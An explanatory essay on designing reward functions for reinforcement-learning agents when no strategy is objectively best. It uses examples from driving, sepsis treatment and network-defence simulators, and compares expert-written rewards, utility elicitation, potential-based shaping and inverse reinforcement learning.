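# Specifying rewards for agents when no objectively best strategy exists: expert estimates and automated inference

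## What a reward function does, and when no strategy is objectively best

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to train strong players of Go, chess and poker, and have tried it on driving, intensive care treatment and computer network defence. In every case a person has to supply the reward function, the rule that turns events into numbers. Writing this rule is quick for a board game, but it is arguably the hardest part of the job for the other tasks, because the people who know the field best disagree about which behaviour is best or cannot show that they are right.

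### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually write the agent's task down as a Markov decision process. In the version that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use, it has these parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in, with a probability for each of being the starting one
- a set of actions A
- a transition function p, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
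- a reward function r(s, a, s′), which gives the agent a number for that step
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing.

A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ: G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … A policy, π (a "strategy" in everyday language), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Because chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different trajectories, so a policy is judged by its expected return, the average over all of them. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

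*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward is 0 until the end, then +100 if the patient survives or −100 if the patient dies. With γ at 0.95, about 13 decisions per patient and a death rate of 21%, the doctors' own policy has an expected return of roughly (79 − 21) × 0.95¹³, or 30. This number is meaningful only relative to the chosen reward. If a death scored −300 instead, the same doctors treating the same patients would have an expected return of about 8.

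Even the discount factor involves a judgement. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, a study of temperature and blood-pressure control, sets γ at 0.99 so that a late death counts nearly as much as an early one. Because the agent acts every two hours, this discounts a reward one day away by about 11% and a reward one week away by more than half. The longer a patient stays, the less a death at the end of the stay counts relative to an early one.

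A policy is "optimal" only under a particular reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a performance measure ranks all policies from best to worst, and that a different measure typically ranks them differently. Even a flawless learning algorithm therefore finds only the best policy under the measure it optimizes.

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives a small example in which an agent has to cross a grid to a goal in the least time. If the agent gets −1 for every move until it arrives, the return is minus the travel time, so the best policy takes the fastest route. A similar-sounding reward gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Without discounting, the return is then the number of moves towards the goal, so an agent that steps back and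 forth forever collects more reward than one that arrives.

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change how policies rank. Only the relative sizes matter, so a reward function is a set of exchange rates, such as how many minutes of delay are as bad as one scratched bumper. In the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto conjecture that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward, which they call the reward hypothesis. If it is true, a suitable reward exists for any goal somebody already has, but the exchange rates still have to be found some other way. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in that textbook on designing a reward where no performance measure exists yet.

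### Hard to find, or never defined

People say of chess and of driving alike that nobody knows the best strategy, and they mean different things.

In chess, the rules define winning. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the expected return is exactly the probability of winning, as Knox points out (leaving draws aside). The remaining difficulty is computing the best move. Exhaustive tables of perfect play cover only endings with up to seven pieces on the board, and nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position. Still, two players who disagree about a move can get closer to an answer with a faster computer, by searching deeper or playing on from the position a thousand times and comparing results on a measure they both accepted beforehand.

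Two engineers who disagree about how cautiously a car should drive can run the same simulation for a year, see the same collision counts and still disagree, because no strategy is optimal until somebody fixes the reward. In practice, problems with learning and problems with the reward often occur together and are easy to confuse. Knox and colleagues, reviewing published work on self-driving agents, note that several papers leave out the return and report other measures. A reader then cannot tell whether frequent collisions come from weak learning or from a reward that permits them.

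### Where the standard goes missing

Driving has no agreed standard because it involves many considerations and affects many people. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to turn each of these into a measured quantity, called a reward feature, and then weight and combine the features into one number. Passengers, taxi firms, regulators, cyclists and residents would each choose different weights. The right weights for the same car may also change when it enters a region with a different driving culture.

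Published rewards differ widely. Knox's slides include one that Isele and colleagues built in 2018 for crossing intersections, in which a collision subtracts 10 and arrival adds 1. In another, from Wang and colleagues in 2020, a collision subtracts 50 and arrival adds 100. Relative to arrival, a collision weighs twenty times as much in the first reward as in the second, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and both rewards have other terms. Official statistics do not settle how to weigh these outcomes either. California requires companies to report every collision and their miles per disengagement, which is the distance between moments when the automatic system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. Both measures cover only distance and one kind of bad event, and leave out the rest of the list. One can also worsen while the other improves, because a nervous safety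 driver who takes over often will lower the miles per disengagement but may well prevent collisions.

Knox and colleagues presume that any sensible group of stakeholders would agree that leaving a car parked is better than sending it into a certain collision. Such agreement covers only the extremes, and most driving decisions lie between them.

Network defence also never finishes, so it has no final result to score. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) contrasts it with chess because attackers do not wait their turn, the defender sees only part of the network, and no state counts as a definitive win for the defender. Designers instead score conditions and actions along the way. In Yawning Titan, a well-established simulator for training defensive agents, the penalty is 1 for restoring a machine, 8 for adding a deceptive machine and 10 for isolating a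 machine, while doing nothing earns a reward of 0.5. Isolating one machine is therefore penalised as much as restoring ten. Bates and colleagues find these values somewhat intuitive but arbitrary, with no clear justification for their sizes, and they admit that the penalty they gave to a new decoy action was also arbitrary.

Defenders want few compromised machines, so Bates and colleagues count them as a task metric, a measure of success that does not depend on the reward used in training. This metric is useful for many comparisons, but it does not rank every outcome. In a second simulator, a small company network called CAGE 2, they trained some agents on a simple reward, given only while no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the users' part of the network. Attackers hit the critical operational server an average of 0.28 times per episode against these agents, compared with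 0.03 times against agents trained on the simulator's standard reward. But against the simple-reward agents, attackers gained high-level privileges on operational machines only 0.33 times instead of 8.12, and on machines in the middle tier of the network 1.31 times instead of 21.80. Bates and colleagues judge the simple-reward agents better aligned with the aims of network security. Many defenders would probably agree, but a firm whose whole business depends on the critical server might not.

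In medicine, a patient's survival or death is a clear outcome, but death may come days after a series of decisions, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, and nearer goals such as a steady blood pressure may track survival only weakly. Each patient also goes through only one course of treatment, so nobody observes how the same patient would have fared under another. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent on the sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better because it had hardly been tried. This recommendation makes little clinical sense, but the records could not contradict it, and nobody may test it on patients. *Chronic Kidney Disease-Mineral and Bone Disorder Management in 4D* describes the same problem with data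 on drug decisions in kidney disease, which very often don't include a correct answer.

Strictly, that is a shortage of evidence, which could exist even if doctors agreed on a standard. But they have not quite agreed on the standard either. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes one sepsis reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and others built on the SOFA score, a 24-point scale of organ failure. The brain-injury study uses +50 or −50 for survival or death at 28 days, and subracts 0.3 for each point by which the SOFA score worsens. Before discounting, the SOFA term can shift a patient's return by about 7 at most, compared with a difference of 100 between survival and death. The formula therefore implies that one point of organ failure is worth something like 0.3% of a life, whether or not anyone intended it.

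Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, stop counting outcomes even earlier, when the patient leaves intensive care. They argue that an agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilising and discharging a patient is a poor choice. This is a fair argument about learning, but a patient's family could reasonably reply that they care about those 60 days. Survival alone may also be too crude a goal. Xu and colleagues want the quality of recovery to count, since an agent rewarded only for survival may achieve it through aggressive and harmful interventions. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) suggests considering how healthy survivors are on release, or even how long they can expect to live.

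### Two experts and one car

Muslimani and colleagues work through a simple driving example. A safe drive scores +10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. One policy completes the drive safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%. Suppose expert A chose those scores, and expert B, who knows just as much about cars, would change only the crash score, to −200.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
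|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | +10 | +10 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −50 | −200 |
| Driving, with 10% crashes | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 20 = −11 |
| Better policy | drive | stay parked |

An agent trained on A's reward will drive, an agent trained on B's will stay in the garage, and each is optimal under its own reward. Parking becomes the better choice when the score for a crash is below −90. With enough runs, the simulator can estimate the 10% crash probability to several decimal places, but it can't determine which expert is right, because how bad a crash is compared with a missed trip is an input.

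The two experts rank the outcomes identically, with a safe drive first, parking second and a crash last. They disagree about how much risk of a crash to accept before parking becomes the better choice. A's crash score implies accepting up to one crash in 6 drives, and B's implies accepting up to one in 21. An interviewer who asked only for the ranking would miss this disagreement.

The lack of an objective standard matters only when the crash rate lies between A's and B's thresholds, because only then do they disagree. If engineers improve the car until it crashes on 1% of drives, driving is worth 9.4 to A and 7.9 to B, and both would send it out. If the car crashed on half its drives, both would park it. So even when no policy is objectively best, some policies can be worse than others under both rewards.

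### What it would mean to check the reward

A's −50 has no known correct value to compare it with, as an engineer would when validating a measuring instrument, so it has to be checked against a person's judgement. Muslimani and colleagues define a reward function as aligned to the extent that it preserves the preferences of a human stakeholder. To test this, one can ask the person to rank some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and see whether the expected returns fall in the same order. Knox's slides use the same figures, +10, 0 and −50, with a stakeholder who would rather park than accept a 10% chance of crashing. The gamble's expected return of 4 is a mistake in the reward for that person, but correct for someone who would take the gamble.

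Validation in this sense is always relative to a particular person. When A and B differ, it can confirm that each reward suits its own author, but it gives no basis for choosing between them. In laboratory tests, experimenters avoid this problem by treating one reward, the reference reward, as correct and measuring how closely each method's result matches it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses two different reference rewards in each of its three simulated environments, and acknowledges that no reference reward would exist in real use. A high score in such a test is evidence that a method can recover a standard someone already holds.

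Researchers hold three views on where the reward should come from. The first is that people who know the field should write it, term by term. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a formal version of this approach that non-experts can also follow. Researchers who hold the second view distrust stated numbers and infer the reward from recorded behaviour, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The third view is that the reward should come from what experts say, such as which of two runs is better, or a description in ordinary language that a language model turns into code. These views overlap. In Shi and Knox's process, people break the task into fundamental objectives and choose measurable outcomes that capture them, an algorithm selects which of those outcomes become terms of the reward, and the weights come from asking people what they prefer.

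## The case for writing the reward from expert judgement

CAGE 2, the small company network in which Bates and colleagues trained some of their agents, comes with a reward that its designers wrote by hand. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give it as a formula with four terms. At every step the defender loses:

- 0.1 for each ordinary host, such as a user's computer, on which the attacker has full administrator rights
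- 1 for each server on which the attacker has such rights
- 1 if the defender restores a machine, which means resetting it to a clean state
- 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, on which the factory depends.

The attacker starts every episode in control of one user's computer, and the defender cannot change that, so the formula does not count this computer. The other numbers are exchange rates, and anyone can work out the trade-offs they imply.

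| Event | Penalty | Number equal to one disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 | 1 |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 | 10 |
| Attacker controls a server for one step | 1 | 10 |
| Attacker controls an ordinary host for one step | 0.1 | 100 |

Restoring an ordinary host gains the defender points overall if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps, while restoring a server breaks even after one. Both figures leave out the harm an attacker does by moving on to other machines. The network in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has four other user computers, three operational hosts, three enterprise servers and the operational server. If an attacker controls all seven hosts and four servers, the defender loses 7 × 0.1 + 4 × 1 = 4.7 points per step, so the defender loses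 more points from a single disruption than from two steps of total control.

The main attraction of a written reward is that people can argue about it one term at a time. A security manager who has never trained an agent can read this one and object to it. A firm that holds medical records, for example, would probably consider an attacker taking total control of its network far worse than a brief stoppage in production, and would want a higher penalty for compromised servers. The designer can then raise that penalty without changing the other terms.

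The rate of ten restores to one disruption is a value trade-off, like the crash score in the driving example. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Every automatic defender makes this trade-off, even if its designers never wrote it down, because any policy restores machines at some rate and lets some attacks through. Writing the rate down at least lets the firm see which trade-off it is getting.

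Experts can also write a reward without records of anyone doing the task. CAGE 4, a later network in the series, represents a military base with patrol drones during a conflict between two fictional countries. Nobody had defended this network before, so there was no behaviour from which to infer a reward, but the designers could still write one.

The reward can also set a target beyond what anyone achieves at present. The best possible score in CAGE 2 is zero, regardless of how well existing defenders do, and it requires that the attacker never takes another machine and the defender never restores one. Against an attacker that knew the network's layout, one of the strongest entries that Kiely and colleagues evaluated lost between 11 and 12 points on average over 100 steps, a little more than the penalty for one disruption. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement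 Learning*, credits reward maximisation with solutions that experts did not know of, but warns that it also leads to unexpected behaviour when the reward is wrong.

### Amending a written reward

CAGE 2 applies a penalty of 1 for restoring any machine, so wiping a spare laptop is penalised as heavily as taking down the operational server for a reset. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) notes that restoring is the only defensive action with a penalty. The penalty is a crude stand-in for the interruption to people's work, which the designers presumably cared about.

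The rules of *CAGE Challenge 4*, from TTCP (a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries), measure that interruption directly. The simulation includes ordinary users, and the defenders lose points whenever a user cannot work or cannot reach a service. A restore makes the machine unavailable for five steps, so the points lost depend on whom it interrupts. The penalties also change with the mission. In one operational zone, the penalty for a failed piece of work rises from 1 point during planning to 10 while that zone's mission is running, and so does the penalty for an intrusion. These penalties are listed in a table, so anyone who thinks a tenfold rise is too steep can point to the line that sets it.

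But a reader of the published tables would still misjudge the scores, because the tables omit a penalty. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, read the simulator's code and found that it also deducts one point for every restore, even when it discards the restore because the agent is still busy with its previous action. This deduction makes up 41.4% of the points that KEEP, one of the two standard defenders, loses in the usual setting. It also accounts for most of the apparent difference in quality between KEEP and the other defender, 40.3 of 50.89 points.

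In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found a related fault in CAGE 2, where only certain types of attack reliably triggered the penalty for compromised machines. So a readable written reward is useful only to the extent that the code matches it. I still count these cases partly in favour of writing rewards down, because the researchers could recognise the discrepancies only by comparing the code with a stated rule.

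### From objectives to weights

Kiely and colleagues present the CAGE 2 formula with an explanation of what each term is for, but they do not derive the terms' sizes. Decision analysts have had a procedure for deriving such numbers since the 1970s. It comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which studies how to express a person's preferences over several conflicting goals as a single number. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) called deriving these numbers the weakest link in putting decision analysis into practice, and described how to do it with questions that each trade off at most two measures. Shi and Knox's framework of August 2026 adapts the approach to reinforcement learning.

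The designer starts by listing everything the agent should achieve and asking why each item matters. For a car journey, the list might include avoiding traffic and avoiding construction. Both matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces them. Driving smoothly matters because it reduces passengers' discomfort. The designer repeats the question until only objectives that people want for their own sake remain. If the designer skips this step and rewards the agent for avoiding traffic, it would avoid a busy road even when that was the fastest route. People also tend to leave objectives out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research which found that firms often consider too few criteria when they compare strategic options, and that a wider set leads to better decisions.

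Next, each objective needs a measure. In Shi and Knox's example, time is measured as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars and discomfort by a passenger's satisfaction rating. For collisions they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This seems a weak substitute, because an emergency stop that saves a cyclist produces a high reading and clipping a cyclist at low speed may produce hardly any. Where an agent could game one measure, Shi and Knox advise using several, chosen so that the agent could game them all at once only by behaving much as people wanted.

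The resulting list usually contains duplicates. If a traffic jam lengthens the trip and the longer trip burns more fuel, a reward that penalises delay, duration and fuel counts the same jam three times. Shi and Knox draw the measures as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A measure counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. If distance and traffic delay are the only causes of trip duration, selecting both covers duration, but selecting distance alone does not. Each measure has a cost, for example the expense of collecting it, and a standard network-flow algorithm finds the lowest-cost selection that covers everything the designer wants to account for.

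Replacing an effect with its causes partly reverses the first step, in which asking "why?" moved the designer from means to ends. If the graph leaves out a cause, or the causes combine in a way that a weighted sum cannot reproduce, the agent may do well on the selected measures but badly on the one they replaced. Shi and Knox also assume that experts can determine the causal relationships, which is a strong assumption in medicine.

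The last step sets the weights. If an expert is asked how important time is compared with money, the answer should depend on how much of each is at stake. Time should hardly affect the choice between routes that differ by thirty seconds, but it should matter a great deal if they differ by an hour. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who rated importance directly did not adjust their ratings for such differences.

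A trade-off question states the amounts, as in "Would you rather arrive ten minutes sooner or pay $8 less?" Someone who chooses to arrive sooner values a minute at 80 cents or more. If the designer already knows that the value lies between zero and $1.60, this answer halves the range, and five well-chosen questions in total narrow it to a range 5 cents wide. The same procedure works with more measures. The reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a measure and each w its weight. Every answer rules out the weights that would have ranked the two options the other way, and Shi and Knox choose each question to cut the remaining set roughly in half. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures times the logarithm of the precision required. Because the options are hypothetical, the designer can ask about journeys that nobody has made.

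Shi and Knox guarantee that the answers never conflict by never asking a question that earlier answers have settled, but this also removes the chance to catch a mistake. Suppose the expert values a minute at $1.10 but mistakenly takes the $8 on the first question. The range becomes zero to 80 cents, every later answer favours time, and the procedure settles just below 80 cents with no sign of the error. Shi and Knox prove results about the number of questions but report no trial with people, so how often this would happen is unknown.

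The older practice includes checking the utility function against the expert's own choices. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers worked out a utility function for each pilot, then compared the pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations with those the function implied, and considered the match satisfactory. Keeney also questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about the trade-off between running short of blood and letting it go out of date. The nurse had no scientific training, but Keeney thought the questioning went very smoothly and the resulting function represented the nurse's preferences reasonably well. These are small studies with two or three measures each, and the second rests on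 Keeney's own impression, but they suggest that people who know a job can state its trade-offs without knowing the mathematics.

Multi-attribute utility theory also specifies when a weighted sum is appropriate. Keeney's conditions are roughly that the trade-off between two measures does not depend on the level of the others, and that a person's attitude to gambles on one measure does not depend on the rest. When they hold, the utility function takes one of two forms. For two measures with utilities u₁ and u₂, these are:

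- additive: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂
- multiplicative: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂u₁u₂

The k's are constants that the analyst obtains by questioning. The extra term in the multiplicative form lets the value of one measure depend on the level of the other. Suppose a firm has two servers, and either can do the work of both. Losing one is a nuisance, but losing both stops the business. CAGE 2 would subtract 1 point for each server lost, even though the second loss does much more harm than the first. A designer can fix this within a weighted sum by adding a measure for "both servers lost", but only after someone has noticed the problem.

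### Adding hints without changing the goal

Experts know what they want and often how to get it. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find a good policy. Reward shaping adds rewards for steps that look helpful, to speed up learning. But the agent can collect these added rewards and neglect the task, like the agent in Knox's grid that steps back and forth forever.

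Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted extras along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

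[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first of these terms is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends. In a run that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The new return is therefore the old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

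In the grid, let the potential be minus the number of moves to the goal, and ignore discounting. The agent then gains 1 for a move towards the goal and loses 1 for a move away. An agent that starts three moves away collects 3 in extra reward on the direct route. If it first steps back, it loses 1 and then gains 4, for the same total of 3. Stepping back and forth adds nothing overall. The faulty reward in Knox's example had no penalty for moving away.

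Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes which policy is best in some tasks. This form is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose estimates start at the potentials. The expert's hints therefore act as a first guess, which experience can correct. A bad guess may still slow learning, and the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that stops learning before it finds the best policy.

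The theorem also gives a test for the CAGE 2 reward, which is whether the firm minds a compromised laptop for its own sake or only because the attacker may use it to reach the operational server. In the second case, the 0.1 penalty is a hint, and the designer could turn it into a potential of −0.1 for each compromised host. Leaving discounting aside, the defender would then lose 0.1 when the attacker took a host and regain it when the host was clean again or the episode ended. The actual penalty recurs at every step and is never returned, so it can change which policy is best. Bates and colleagues warn of this kind of bias in the dense rewards that are common in network defence.

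### Evaluating behaviour and guiding learning

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed a more general way to separate goals from hints. They observed that a reward function both evaluates behaviour, by ranking policies from best to worst, and guides the agent while it learns or plans. Designers normally use one function for both purposes, but they could use a separate function for each.

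Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, state the resulting problem formally. The designer has an objective reward R_O, which expresses what the designer wants, and may build a different reward R into the agent. The optimal reward is the one that leads the agent to behave best by the designer's standard:

R* = the R that maximises the expected value of U_O(h), where h is the history that the agent produces when R guides it

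U_O(h) is the average objective reward over that history. If R_O is among the candidates, R* can never do worse than R_O, because the designer could always choose R_O. Only limited agents benefit from a separate guiding reward, since an agent without limitations would already find the best policy under R_O. For instance, an agent that can plan only three moves ahead cannot tell its options apart when the goal is ten moves away, but a bonus for getting closer or for visiting new places can make up for this. Potential-based shaping is a special case of this approach. The general version allows guiding rewards that would mislead a perfect agent but help the designer's imperfect one.

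Finding a good guiding reward takes computation that the agent could have used for planning, so Bratman and colleagues tested whether the search is worthwhile. They gave two kinds of agent the same processor time per decision. One used all of it to plan with the objective reward, and the other used part of it to improve its own guiding reward. The second did better by the designer's standard in several simple environments and in the board game Othello. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar benefit in teams of two agents, where separate guiding rewards also helped the agents specialise in different roles.

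This separation reduces the work of experts who write rewards. They need only say how good each outcome is, and can leave the hints to engineers or an automatic search. A guide suits a particular agent, so engineers may have to replace it when they install a faster planner, but how bad a disruption is relative to a restore doesn't depend on the planner. However, the search for a guide takes the objective reward as given, so if that reward contains an error, a better guide makes the agent pursue the error more effectively.

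## Inferring the reward from what experts do

Some experts cannot supply an objective reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a driver weighs on a highway: the distance to the car in front, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. In practice, engineers adjust the weight on each factor by hand until the behaviour looks right. People teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, not by reciting weights.

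Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to agents. An analyst records an expert at work, an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, and engineers train an agent on the result. The expert never has to state a number, and the recordings often exist already. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) mentions a collection of car trajectories from freeway entry ramps, from which an analyst could infer how drivers weigh speed against safety when they merge.

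### Copying actions or inferring the reward

An engineer with such recordings could skip the reward and train a network to predict the expert's action in each situation, which is called behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains its main weakness. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation that the expert rarely or never entered. The agent has little to copy there, so it makes more mistakes and moves further from the situations the expert recorded. If a cloned driver has an independent 1% chance of error at each decision, about 63% of runs of 100 decisions contain at least one error. One remedy is to let the clone act and then ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, but a hospital can hardly let a partly trained agent treat patients to collect those situations.

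Cloning can also need many more demonstrations than IRL. Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions that each had their own reward, usually zero. Their IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's action in cells where it had been recorded, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. That program needs an example for each cell that matters, and the grid has 16,384 cells, whereas the reward consists of only 64 numbers. The test favoured IRL, however, because the expert was perfect and one number per region could express the true reward exactly.

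Supporters of IRL also argue that a reward carries over to new situations. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe copying an expert as learning how the expert solves a task, and IRL as learning why the expert acts that way. According to Arora and Doshi, even a slight change in the environment, such as less predictable movements, can make a copied policy unusable without affecting the reward. For example, if a firm adds a server to its network, a defender trained to copy an expert has no recorded action for it. If the reward subtracts a point for each compromised server, engineers can include the new server in the count and retrain the defender. But if the new server holds medical records and the old network had none, the recordings contain no evidence of how bad a leak would be.

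### A margin over every alternative

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a case that leaves little to guess. The number of states is finite, and the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. Call that action a*, whatever it happens to be in each state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

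R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a. The product (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state if the expert continues as observed. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

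Suppose there are two rooms, and at every step the agent chooses which one to be in next. If the expert always chooses room B, the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 5 for B and 4 for A satisfy it, and so do 100 and 0. Rewards of 0 for both rooms also satisfy it, because every policy is optimal when the rewards are equal.

Ng and Russell choose among these candidates with two heuristics, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in plain terms. The expert's action should beat the next best action by as much as possible, and the reward should be zero in most states. Together they give the problem

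maximise Σ_s (value of a* in s − value of the next best action in s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the condition above and a cap on the size of any reward. The constant λ controls how strongly the analyst favours simple rewards. A standard linear-programming solver can find the answer.

In the two rooms, with rewards between 0 and 100, R(B) = 100 and R(A) = 0 when λ is below 2, and both rewards are zero when λ is above 2. The expert's behaviour supplied only the order of the rooms, while the 100 came from the analyst's cap. In larger problems the expert's choices involve trade-offs, so the condition can also narrow down the exchange rates. The heuristics then determine which values are chosen from the range that remains. This matters for a reward like the one in CAGE 2, where people can easily agree that a disruption is worse than a restore but would argue about whether it is ten times worse.

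Ng and Russell also gave a version for experts known only from recorded runs, with the reward as a weighted sum of features. It finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms the policies generated so far, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. All these versions assume that the expert is optimal. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features inevitably miss something the expert cared about. There may then be no single reward under which the expert clearly outperforms other policies.

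### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng dropped the aim of finding the expert's true reward. They asked only for a policy that would do as well as the expert under that reward, whatever it was. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, then

expected return of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as which lane the car is in, and w lists their weights. The vector μ(π) contains the expected feature counts, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates. If an agent's counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

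|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

for any weights whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1. So an agent that collides as often as the expert and spends as long in each lane earns nearly the same return, and nobody needs to know the weights.

The algorithm finds such an agent in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
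3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal under those weights, add it to the set and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends, and that with k features it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

recorded runs, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For 15 features, an error of 10% of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 19,000 runs. The bound covers the worst case, and their own driving test used one run of two minutes for each style.

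In that test, one of the two researchers drove on a simulated highway in five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style. In the nice style, the collision count was 0 for the driver and 0.0001 for the learned policy, and in the nasty style it was 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learned policy. The inferred weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one. The algorithm learned bad driving as readily as good driving, which is the correct result if it is meant to adopt the expert's aims.

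The weights were less reliable than the behaviour. In one driving style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored other cars. The algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. The driver had used neither lane, so nothing in the recording justified rating the right lane almost twice as bad as the left. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

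The loop also returns a set of policies, and the guarantee covers either the best one or a random mixture of them. For the driving test, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. That is easy for people who know what nasty driving looks like, but much harder when nobody can recognise the best play. Mixing avoids the inspection but can produce strange behaviour. If speed were the only feature, an agent that parked on half its trips and drove at 100 km/h on the rest would match an expert who always drove at 50. Syed et al. (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a way to turn any mixture into a single policy, with a method that ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. Two policies with the same feature averages can still differ in ways that the features leave out.

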